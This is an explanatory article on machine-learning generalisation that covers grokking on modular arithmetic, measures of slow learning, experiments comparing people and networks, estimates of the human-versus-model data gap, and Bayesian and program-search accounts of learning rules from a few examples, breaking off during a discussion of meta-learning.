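# Why neural networks generalise more slowly than humans, and what speeds up the move from memorisation to generalisation

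## What does it mean to say that a network generalises slowly?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is the ability to give correct answers on examples that were not in the training data. People can often generalise from very few examples. Given 2, 4, 6, nearly everyone continues with 8. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, seem to need far more. Under some conditions, a network fits every training example but still fails on new ones for thousands more rounds of training, then rather suddenly starts to get them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. A network can be slow in several ways, and a change that reduces one kind of slowness may worsen another, so any comparison with people needs to specify which kind.

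### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. Each such update is called a step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Most steps use only a batch of the examples, so an epoch usually takes several steps, such as ten for 1,000 examples in batches of 100.

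Researchers hold back part of the data to test whether the network has learned a rule. They use the training set to update the network and the test set (many papers say "validation set") only to check it. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Memorisation means fitting the training examples one by one, in a way that does not help on new examples. A network that scores well on its training set and badly on its test set has overfitted. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) compares this to drawing a wiggly line through every dot on a chart, which fits the training data perfectly but misses new dots.

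Regularisation is the general name for techniques against overfitting. The one that matters most in research on grokking is weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. In the form that Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives for plain gradient descent, each weight w changes as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The last term is the ordinary gradient step. The factor in front of w is just below one. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight loses a thousandth of its size at every step unless the gradient builds it up again. A weight therefore stays large only if its size helps lower the loss. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares.

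A cruder remedy is to stop training early. When test loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling, practitioners have usually assumed that further training won't help.

### The original grokking experiment

The standard test task for grokking is modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. On a clock with p positions, numbered 0 to p − 1, results wrap round in the same way. Division undoes multiplication. On a seven-position clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is one full turn plus 3. If p is prime, every division by a nonzero number has exactly one answer. A complete division table then has p × (p − 1) entries, or 42 for the seven-position clock and 97 × 96 = 9,312 for a 97-position clock.

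In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a random half of the entries in the 97-position table, 4,656 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The share of all possible examples used for training is called the training fraction, here 50 per cent. The network was a small Transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Each number entered the network as a separate arbitrary symbol, with no digits, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the blanks of a table from the entries already there.

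Training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy at that point was about 1 per cent, no better than guessing among the 97 possible answers. It improved very little until about step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only near step one million. Test loss got worse from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, so anyone who had stopped the run early would have seen the usual signs of overfitting and concluded that it had failed.

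The discovery was an accident. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI researchers Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model has to process before it can add any two numbers, and accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. In Alethea Power's conference account, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. The name "grokking" comes from a novel by Robert Heinlein, where to grok something is to understand it so thoroughly that one merges with it.

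The famous run is more extreme than most that followed. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for this run and raised their usual limit of 100,000 steps to a million to show how late generalisation can begin. They found that such long gaps were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network generalised at all. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) illustrates the phenomenon with a milder case, in which the network fits the training set within the first 1,000 epochs, stagnates until about epoch 4,000, and reaches high test accuracy between epochs 4,000 and 8,000.

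Power and colleagues also trained a network to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. It memorised its training examples but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when the training set contained 95 per cent of the possible input pairs. Any statement about how long generalisation takes therefore depends on how long the experimenters were prepared to train the network.

### Time to generalise and generalisation delay

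Slow generalisation can mean a long time to generalise, measured from the start of training until test accuracy passes a set threshold, or a long generalisation delay, measured from when the network has fitted its training set until it generalises. The two are easy to confuse because they are almost equal in the famous run, where memorisation took less than a thousandth of the million steps.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, define both precisely for modular division. Their time to generalise is the first epoch at which test accuracy reaches 99 per cent. Their delay is

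delay = max(0, E_test − E_train)

where E_train is the first epoch with training accuracy of at least 99 per cent and E_test the first with test accuracy of at least 98 per cent. They set the test threshold slightly lower because some networks hovered above 98 per cent for many epochs, and they did not want to count that as grokking. A delay of zero means that the network generalised no later than it fitted its training data. Many small networks in their experiments did just that.

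The delay is the time between memorisation and generalisation, so it can grow either because generalisation comes later or because memorisation comes sooner. A longer delay therefore does not prove that the network takes longer to learn the rule. Song and Ye found that as their networks grew, the time needed to memorise random answers fell more steeply than the time needed to generalise, and a delay appeared where there had been none.

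### Four meanings of "slow"

A learner may be slow because it needs many distinct examples to reach a given performance, which is called low sample efficiency. It may also be slow because it needs many repetitions of each example, regardless of how many examples there are. It may show a long generalisation delay, or it may use a lot of computation.

The number of times each example passes through the network equals the number of training steps times the batch size, divided by the number of distinct examples. Total computation is roughly the number of steps times the computation per step, which is greater for larger networks. Halving the training set while keeping the number of steps and the batch size fixed therefore doubles the repetitions of each example but leaves total computation unchanged.

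By the first three measures, the run by Power and colleagues looks very poor. It used 4,656 distinct examples, half of all possible examples. If it kept to their usual batch size of 512, an epoch took about nine steps, and the network processed each example about 110,000 times before test accuracy neared 100 per cent. The delay took up nearly all of the million steps. Yet the run used little computation by the standards of the field, because the network is tiny. Power and colleagues recommend such experiments because researchers can reproduce them quickly on a single graphics processor.

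An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Networks A and B learn the same rule, both with batches of 500 examples. B is larger, so each of its steps takes three times as much computation, and it has only half as many examples to learn from. A's training curve rises gradually, and its test curve follows not far behind. B's training curve rises almost at once, but its test curve stays flat and low for a long time before jumping.

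| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Training accuracy passes 99% at step | 4,000 | 500 |
| Test accuracy passes 99% at step (time to generalise) | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Generalisation delay, in steps | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Repetitions of each example before generalising | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Computation before generalising (one step of A = 1) | 6,000 | 15,000 |

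B generalises 1,000 steps sooner than A and from half the data, though most people who saw the two charts would call B the slower one because its delay is more than twice as long. B also repeats each example more often and takes more compute to train. It is the better choice for someone with few examples and plenty of compute, while A suits someone in the reverse situation.

Power and colleagues observed that networks trained on less data, within limits, still reached perfect test accuracy but needed many more training steps. They described this as a way to trade computation for data.

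People who say that humans learn faster than networks usually mean that a child or an adult can learn a rule from a few distinct examples. Other comparisons are more about repetition. In Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, Richard Baraniuk, an engineer at Rice University, likens grokking to the saying that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. This loose analogy concerns how long a learner must rehearse rather than how many different cases the learner must meet. A person could learn a rule from a few examples and still need long practice to become an expert.

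### Why grokking is not a yardstick for the human gap

Grokking is the most vivid example of slow generalisation, but Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call it "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears unless the model size, amount of data and weight decay are just right. It also depends on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things. For this reason, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) criticises the habit of reporting grokking from individual runs, and recommends training many copies and reporting the share that grok. A single training curve, even the famous one, is therefore poor evidence of how long networks typically take to generalise.

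Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, go further and class grokking as an edge case, largely confined to small artificial datasets and of no practical concern in training the most advanced models. They point out that in ordinary large-scale training, test performance follows training performance closely. The best-known counterexamples relied on unusual starting weights or test images. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar note that this took starting weights far larger than normal. The Rice group found grokking on common image collections when they tested with adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to fool the network. Nobody had seen it on those collections with the standard test images.

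Language models provide stronger evidence against the claim that grokking occurs only in toy problems. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports delayed generalisation, at different times for different groups of data, in a model with 7 billion weights that went through its data roughly once. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for five grammatical phenomena. But in both studies the delays affect only parts of what the model learns, unlike in a network that stays at chance on everything for a hundred thousand steps.

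Even where grokking clearly occurs, comparing the network with a person is unfair to the network. The network in the original experiment began with random weights and 97 meaningless symbols. An adult who sees "11 + 2 = 1" already knows how to count and read a clock, and may need only one more example to guess the rule. Much of that advantage disappears if the person sees the same table in unfamiliar letters, such as the mixture of English, Hebrew and Greek that Power and colleagues show their readers. A fair comparison would give people and networks the same examples in the same form and count how many distinct examples each needs to generalise.

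## How large is the gap between people and networks when it is measured?

Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, came close to a fair comparison. They taught people and image-recognition networks to sort the same unfamiliar objects into the same three categories. They tested both on new images after every pass through the training set. People and networks learned about equally well from the same number of examples, but only the networks did much better on the training images than on new ones.

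### The same 36 images for people and networks

The objects were shapes that Huber and colleagues generated with an algorithm that imitates biological descent, so members of a category resemble each other as relatives do but share no single defining feature. The training set had 36 images, which showed six objects from each category at two angles. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, then chose a category and were told whether they were right. After each of the six epochs, they took a test without feedback on 51 new images, some showing the training objects from new angles and others showing new objects.

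Twelve people took part, and the analysis covers seven of them. The six networks were three classic designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three newer ones (ViT, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet). All six had already learned to recognise everyday things by training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Huber and colleagues chose pre-trained networks to compensate for at least some of an adult's visual experience. They then trained each network twenty times on the 36 images.

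| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation lag (ΔG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.96% | 75.35% | 0.002 |
| Classic networks | 92.27% | 74.64% | 0.107 to 0.232 |
| Newer networks | 96.34% | 83.13% | 0.048 to 0.256 |

The accuracies for people come from the sixth epoch, while those for networks come from their best epoch, because some networks got worse towards the end. This slightly favours the networks.

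Huber and colleagues measured sample efficiency as the rise in test accuracy during each epoch divided by the number of training images. Adding up the six epochs cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final test accuracy minus the 33.33 per cent expected from guessing, divided by 36. For people, this comes to about 1.17 percentage points per image. Measured up to their best epoch, the classic networks gained 1.15 points per image and the newer ones 1.38, so people have no advantage by this measure.

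The generalisation lag is

ΔG = mean of (training accuracy − test accuracy)

where the mean runs over the epochs in which training accuracy is significantly above chance and test accuracy has not yet begun to fall. The human value of 0.002 is a fifth of a percentage point. ConvNeXt had the smallest lag of the networks, at about 5 points, and EfficientNet the largest, at about 26. Neither the size of a network nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its lag.

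Networks can learn as efficiently as people and still show a larger lag, because they did at least as well as people on new images and better on the training images. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first pick up features specific to the training images and later refine them into more general ones, while people form general categories from the start. The results would also fit a limit on human memory. People who glimpse 36 similar shapes for a third of a second each may be unable to memorise them, and a learner that cannot memorise will have a small ΔG whether or not it is especially good at generalising. The timing of the measurements may also hide a small human advantage on familiar images, because training accuracy comes from answers given during an epoch, while the learner is still improving, and test accuracy comes from the end of it.

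The human average comes from only seven people, all of whom learned the task, whereas the network results include every run. Of the five excluded participants, one scored above chance from the outset and four showed no clear sign of learning. The claim that people generalise immediately therefore applies only to successful learners. Keeping the four non-learners would probably have lowered the human score, so the exclusions cannot explain why people failed to beat the networks. Huber and colleagues also used only one set of objects and one set of training settings, and they call for the experiment to be repeated with others.

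The lag is a difference in accuracy rather than time, so it does not directly measure the generalisation delay. By the second epoch, both people and networks scored significantly above chance on new images. Unlike the network in the original grokking experiment, none of these networks stayed at chance after fitting the training set.

### The first few examples

Huber and colleagues gave their first test after a full pass through 36 images, but people's advantage may appear earlier. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, measured learning one image at a time. Seventy people learned online to tell apart pairs of new objects, with 64 pairs in all and 100 trials per pair. No image appeared twice, so memorising individual images did not help and every trial tested generalisation.

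People could only guess on the first trial, but they were right 65 per cent of the time on the second. They needed about four examples to reach 75 per cent, and averaged 87 per cent by the hundredth trial. Lee and DiCarlo compared them with 2,408 models, each of which represented images using a fixed layer of a network trained on ImageNet and learned only a simple decision rule on top. All the models did worse than people over the first five trials, but many had matched or beaten them by trials 95 to 100. Over all 100 trials, the best model averaged 88 per cent and the average person 82 per cent, although five individuals beat that model with an average of 92 per cent.

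In a second experiment, people practised on a single image of each object and then had to recognise altered versions. They did so almost perfectly when the object was moved, rotated in the plane of the picture or shown against a new background. The models that had best matched human learning in the first experiment did worse than people when the image was blurred or noisy, had missing pixels or showed the object at a different size.

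These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Huber and colleagues. People lead over the first handful of examples, but the lead has disappeared or even reversed after a few dozen, so a test after 36 images would miss most of it. Lee and DiCarlo also kept most of each model frozen, which may have held the models back, though they still caught up later. On tasks like these, the measured gap is a few images, far smaller than the thousands-fold differences that people often quote.

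A comparison with children had more mixed results. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, a common type of image recogniser. Each category depended on shape, size or surface pattern. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. In half the conditions, Qiu and Leong arranged the pairs to make the relevant feature stand out.

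With one labelled pair and the helpful arrangement, children scored 100 per cent on shape and the network scored 53 per cent, which is close to chance. On size, the children scored 69 per cent and the network 91 per cent. When the arrangement was unhelpful, children given all six labels scored 48 per cent on size and the network scored 100 per cent. More labels generally helped the network but did not reliably help the children. Whether a child or a network learns faster from these examples therefore depends on the feature that defines the category. Children favour shape, which is usually a good guide to what things are called.

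The two learners were also less closely matched than it sounds. The network went through its training data 200 times, while each child saw each pair once, for six seconds. For the unlabelled pairs, Qiu and Leong told the network whether the two objects belonged to the same category, but told the children only to look. The children's score was the share of the six true category members they picked, so wrongly picking a non-member did not lower it, whereas the network's score covered every image.

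### How many years would a network have to watch?

All the adults in these experiments had years of visual experience, and most of the networks had been trained on ImageNet. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, examined how much experience a network needs to acquire that background. He trained networks on 1,301 hours (about 54 days) of unlabelled video, mostly feature films or recordings from head-mounted cameras. He then gave them 13 labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, as many as people in an earlier experiment could consult.

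The networks included the right label among their first five guesses about 43 per cent of the time. Orhan assumed that people would score at least 90 per cent. To estimate how much video the networks would need to reach that score, he also trained networks on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, then extended a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale. The lines reached 90 per cent at 0.9 million years of video for one training method and 1.4 billion years for the other.

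These are the most dramatic estimates in the literature, but they depend heavily on how the network is tested. When Orhan roughly doubled the number of labelled photographs, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. When he trained a simple classifier on top of the network with all of ImageNet's labels, they fell to 3.9 years and about 1,000 years. He regards that last test as irrelevant to the comparison with people, who had only a few labelled photographs. Even so, estimates that change by several orders of magnitude with the choice of test cannot establish the size of the gap.

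Orhan later reached a different conclusion. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), he increased the size of the networks and the resolution of the images, as well as the amount of video, which had grown to nearly 5,000 hours. He projected that a network with 2.5 billion weights would reach 93.6 per cent after 20,000 hours of video, equivalent to 2.3 years without sleep. That projection uses the larger number of labelled photographs. With the smaller number, which matches the human experiment, the projected score falls to 83.5 per cent. The best network he trained scored 71.4 per cent with the larger number and 59.8 per cent with the smaller. Both papers estimate that a small network working with small images would need at least a million years of video, but they differ on whether that result applies to networks in general.

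More recent work suggests that the kind of visual experience matters too. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) examines models that learn words by linking them to what is in view at the time. These models improve far more with added data when their visual part comes from a network trained on internet images than when it comes from one trained on children's head-camera video. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in learning to see from such video, before word learning begins. The models' learning curves also differ substantially in shape from children's.

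A child's view can be excellent training material for a network if we know where the child is looking. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) tracked toddlers' eyes during play and trained networks only on the part of the scene around where they were looking. Twelve minutes of play were enough for the networks to learn to recognise individual objects from different angles. Networks trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse. Toddlers look for a long time at objects they are holding, and turn the objects as they look. Part of children's apparent advantage in learning may therefore come from the examples they choose rather than from a better learning algorithm.

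### Words heard and words read

The most widely quoted gap is in language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Patel calls this "close to a million fold difference".

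Patel's own figures mostly give a gap of less than a million-fold. Ten trillion tokens are 50,000 times the 200 million he estimates for a person, and 100 trillion are 500,000 times as many. A million-fold gap would take 200 trillion. Leading open models have disclosed training sets of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times his figure for a person. He also counts each word as one token, although words often break into several, and correcting for this would shrink the ratio a little further.

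The amount of language a child takes in is just as uncertain. Gilkerson and colleagues, who recorded children between 2 and 48 months old, estimated in 2017 that adults speak a few million words a year around a child. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard tens of millions. This leaves out reading and the speech of other children, and researchers often use 100 million words by about age 13 as a round figure. With 50 million words instead of 200 million, every ratio above would be four times as large.

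But the ratio of a language model's training data to a person's does not show how much data each needs to reach the same ability. The model's trillions of tokens cover dozens of languages, most programming languages, and more law and chemistry than anyone could read, and no person learns all of that from 200 million words. A better test is to give a model roughly as many words as a child gets and see what it can do.

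In the BabyLM challenge, a competition for researchers, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The organisers reported that, on the challenge's tests, the winning entries in the first round, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants ordered the text from simple to difficult, like a school curriculum, but this brought little improvement. The tests cover grammar and language understanding, a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with words. For grammar at least, a factor of 100,000 in training text greatly overstates how much more networks need than people. Nobody has shown that a network can reach human level in conversation, planning or common sense with only as many words as a child gets.

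### What should count as data?

The size of the gap depends on what counts as an example. Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving, and most of what a word means to them comes from these experiences. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap to a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens falls to between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

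Counting data in bits can even reverse the gap between people and networks. In 2006, Koch and colleagues extrapolated from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds in the first 12 years, so one eye would send about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in that time. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits per token, takes up 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, about a third as much.

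Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth lack a large part of this stream and are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the raw volume of sensory data, most of which is repetitive because one moment looks much like the next. But the argument doesn't restore the estimate of a million-fold gap, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around. The example shows that no single sense is indispensable, but it doesn't show how much the senses contribute together.

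A second proposal is to count what a learner does with its experience afterwards. Brains appear to replay recent events during rest and sleep, and some artificial systems do something similar. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, stores and reanalyses its past play and tries out moves in a learned model of the game. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15 of them. That is about as efficient as a person if only contact with the outside world counts as data. One objection is that human replay takes up time that could have gone to new input, whereas a computer can rehearse millions of extra games without missing any.

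The size of the gap also depends on whether repetition is counted, since a network may go through its training set many times. Patel contrasts a student, who may work through a textbook problem once or twice, with a language model in its later training, which may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. Counting attempts makes networks look worse than counting distinct examples does, but the difference reflects more repetition and computation, not lower sample efficiency. The experiment by Huber and colleagues avoids this problem because every learner went through the same images six times.

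Earlier learning is the hardest factor to quantify. Some people count evolution as a very long training run whose results every child inherits. Patel doubts that the genome can store much of what such a run would have learned. His stronger argument is that an educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a language model that has already read trillions of tokens still trains on worked examples from at least hundreds of experts for each new skill. Inherited knowledge cannot easily explain that difference, because the model has also had long preparation by then. However, such a model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after a single example in its instructions. The amount of new data a trained model needs therefore depends on whether it has to learn the skill permanently or only for one conversation.

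### Do people show a delay as well?

People sometimes struggle with a problem for a long time and then suddenly see the answer. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared such moments in 99 people and 99 very small networks. The participants watched a cloud of coloured dots and pressed one of two keys according to the direction the dots moved. In the hardest trials, few of the dots moved together, and people got only about 60 per cent right. Halfway through, the colour of the dots also began to predict the correct key, but the participants were not told.

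Some participants never noticed that colour had become useful. Löwe and colleagues counted a participant as having a sudden insight if their performance improved more steeply than anyone's in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 participants had a sudden insight, at different times after the change. In the questionnaire afterwards, 57 said they had used colour. Late in the experiment, those 57 got 91.4 per cent of the hardest trials right, compared with 68.7 per cent for the rest.

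The networks had just two inputs, one for motion and one for colour, each with an adjustable gate. Training used regularisation to push the gates towards zero unless they proved useful, and added random noise to the updates. Some of these networks also switched to colour suddenly after a delay, although the same gradual learning rule applied throughout. They had been learning that colour was useful while its nearly closed gate kept it from affecting their answers. A sudden jump in performance therefore need not come from a sudden change inside the learner, and this may also be true of people.

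This resembles grokking mainly in its timing. Löwe's participants had a rule that worked reasonably well and were slow to notice that a better one had become available, whereas a network that groks first memorises its training set and fails on new examples. Neel Nanda, who studies how networks work internally, has cautioned that using the word "grokking" for both people and networks may rest on only a vague analogy. He finds it less obvious that people reach understanding by looking at the same data repeatedly until it clicks. To him it feels more like fitting a new problem into a structure already in his mind.

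A direct test would give people the grokking task itself, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers, but no such experiment appears to have been published. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction* describes the nearest equivalent, an older and much smaller experiment. People saw a shape together with a nonsense syllable such as BEH or FUT and had to learn which syllable came next. There were three shapes and three syllables, giving nine combinations. The hidden rule treats the syllables as the corners of a triangle and the shapes as turns of 0, 120 or 240 degrees, which is the same as addition on a three-position clock.

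Participants did several such tasks in a row, each with new symbols but the same structure. *Categorial Compositionality* describes a version with eight combinations, in which participants repeated all eight until they reached a set standard and then started the next task. The first two answers in each new task can't be predicted, so the experimenters treat them as information from which someone who has grasped the structure can work out the other six. People learned faster over four successive tasks with a structure of this kind, which suggests that they carried over more than a list of answers.

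That is generalisation from very few examples, but it draws on structure learned in the earlier tasks, and the network in the original grokking experiment had no earlier tasks to learn from. Participants also eventually received feedback on all eight combinations, so the experiment cannot show whether people who have memorised part of a table stay at chance on the rest, or for how long. Testing that would require hiding part of a larger table and having people keep practising well after they had memorised the part they could see.

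## What lets people infer a rule from a few examples?

A few examples never determine a rule by themselves, because many rules fit them equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine telling a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking what other strings might be valid. One learner might guess "3,4 -> 5", by counting along the number line. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. Both guesses fit the evidence, but the learners have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit its data equally well. People who infer a rule from a few examples succeed because their bias already favours rules of that kind.

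### A rule against a lookup table

Bayesian inference represents a learner's inductive bias as a prior, which is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. After each example, the learner raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of hypotheses that predicted it badly.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a learner sees entries from a 97-position table and considers two explanations. Either the table shows addition modulo 97, or it is an arbitrary lookup table in which every answer is equally likely to be any of the 97 numbers. The learner thinks addition very unlikely and puts the odds at one to a million. If the rule is addition, each correct answer was certain. If the table is arbitrary, each had a chance of 1 in 97. Every correct example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of addition by 97:

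odds after n examples = 97ⁿ / 1,000,000

| Correct examples seen | Odds (addition : arbitrary table) | Probability given to the right answer on a new sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 : 10,309 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 : 106 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.91 : 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 89 : 1 | 99% |

The odds in favour of the rule are about even after three examples and overwhelming after four. A learner that considered only arbitrary tables would still have only a 1 per cent chance of getting a new sum right after memorising 9,408 of the 9,409 entries.

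The exact prior matters less than the precision of the predictions. If the learner had put the odds at one to a trillion, it would have needed six examples to reach even odds instead of three. If the answers were only yes or no, each example would double the odds, and overcoming the one-in-a-million prior would take 20 examples. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, describes a system based on a similar preference for specific hypotheses, combined with a preference for short programs. It can construct fairly complex programs from a single example. He argues that the standard mathematical frameworks for machine learning do not easily explain how people learn from so little data.

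The first of the illustration's two generous assumptions is that the learner's hypotheses already include addition modulo 97. If the learner gave that rule a prior probability of zero, its probability would stay at zero however many examples supported it.

The second is that the learner knows the symbols are numbers and which number each one stands for. The network in the original grokking experiment started without this information. If 97 arbitrary symbols can stand for the numbers in any order, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ different addition tables. An ideal learner that spread its one-in-a-million prior evenly over all of them could need about 80 examples, instead of four, to be confident that the table was addition with relabelled symbols. That is still far fewer than the 4,656 examples in the original experiment, whose table was about the same size. But no learner could check 10¹⁵⁰ tables one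 by one. Bayes' rule shows why a few examples can be enough in principle, but not where the hypotheses come from or how a learner finds the right one in time.

### Building candidate rules from familiar parts

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, give an influential account of where human hypotheses come from. They distinguish pattern recognition, which means looking for features that predict the right answer, from model building, which means looking for an explanation of how the data came about. They argue that people learn mainly by building causal models. Because these models describe what produces an event, people can also apply them to situations they have never met.

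Two further ingredients are meant to explain how people build such models from so little data. One is compositionality, the ability to make new concepts by combining old ones. For example, "lift" might combine "cause", "go" and "up". A learner with a few dozen parts can express an enormous number of rules, so its possible hypotheses include rules it has never thought of. The other is learning to learn, in which experience with earlier tasks makes later ones easier. The people who got faster over four nonsense-syllable tasks with the same hidden structure may have been doing this.

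Lake and colleagues also emphasise abilities that appear in infancy. Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the character seeks rewards and avoids harm, and then infer which objects are good or bad without touching any of them. Lake and colleagues leave open whether such abilities are innate or learned early, since either way children have them before they tackle most tasks. They expect that future networks could have such abilities built in or learn them from related tasks. Their article synthesises earlier research and doesn't measure how many examples each ingredient saves.

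Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested one version of this idea in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. They collected answers from 389 people on 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. Each rule had eleven trials. On each trial, a participant saw an input list, typed the output they expected and then saw the correct one.

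One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A harder rule turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3] by taking the third, second and first elements, then always the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. About half the participants never worked this out, and the others usually needed three to five examples.

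People gave the correct list 52 per cent of the time, and their accuracy on individual rules ranged from 4 to 87 per cent. For half of the rules, at least one participant needed only a single trial. After eight trials, 54 of the rules had been learned by at least half of the participants, but only two had been learned by everyone. Programming experience made little difference. Participants who reported none averaged 49 per cent, and those with significant experience averaged 53 per cent. People can therefore infer rules from a few examples, but not reliably, even when the puzzles are short and the symbols are familiar.

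To explain these results, Rule and colleagues treat a rule as a small program and learning as a search for a program that produces the right outputs. This search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Their model, MPL, reduces the search by combining ready-made ways of revising a program. For the doubling rule, MPL first memorises the examples by storing them as a program that simply lists them. It then splits each list into its first element and the rest, and merges the resulting lines wherever they share a pattern. This compresses the examples into a short instruction to write the first element twice and then do the same with the rest of the list.

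With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL matched human performance. Fleet, an earlier program-search model that lacks MPL's revision steps, did too. RobustFill, a neural network trained to write programs, did no better than people at the 25th percentile. Codex, a much larger network that OpenAI trained on computer code, learned about as many rules as people at that percentile. Codex dates from 2021, so its score is a poor guide to what current language models can do.

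When Rule and colleagues cut the search to 5,000 steps for the two successful models, Fleet's performance fell sharply, while MPL still learned rules at 84 per cent or more of its earlier rate. Even with 20 steps per trial, MPL stayed within the range of human performance. This makes it more plausible as an account of human thought, because people don't have time for a long search. People gave three-quarters of their answers within 30 seconds, which allows at most 30 to 60 steps if each takes half a second to a second.

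Rule and colleagues designed most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning MPL can use, which helped it somewhat. It also did poorly on rules that require recursion, in which a procedure applies itself repeatedly to what is left of a list. MPL found a recursive solution in only 34 per cent of runs on these rules, and it got every trial wrong on twelve of them. Some of those twelve were easy for people, such as reversing a list or adding up its elements. The experiment shows that a good set of revision steps can make learning from a few examples feasible, but people evidently have more such steps than MPL does, and nobody has a full list of them.

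### Giving networks a suitable bias

If people can learn from few examples because they have a suitable bias, a network with such a bias should need fewer examples too. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They defined a Bayesian prior by writing a procedure that generates languages from a few building blocks, such as repetition and choice, and produces simple languages more often than complicated ones.

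McCoy and Griffiths then transferred the prior to a network by training it on 25,000 languages generated by the procedure. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on up to 200 strings and tested it on new strings from the same language. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn a new language more quickly. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

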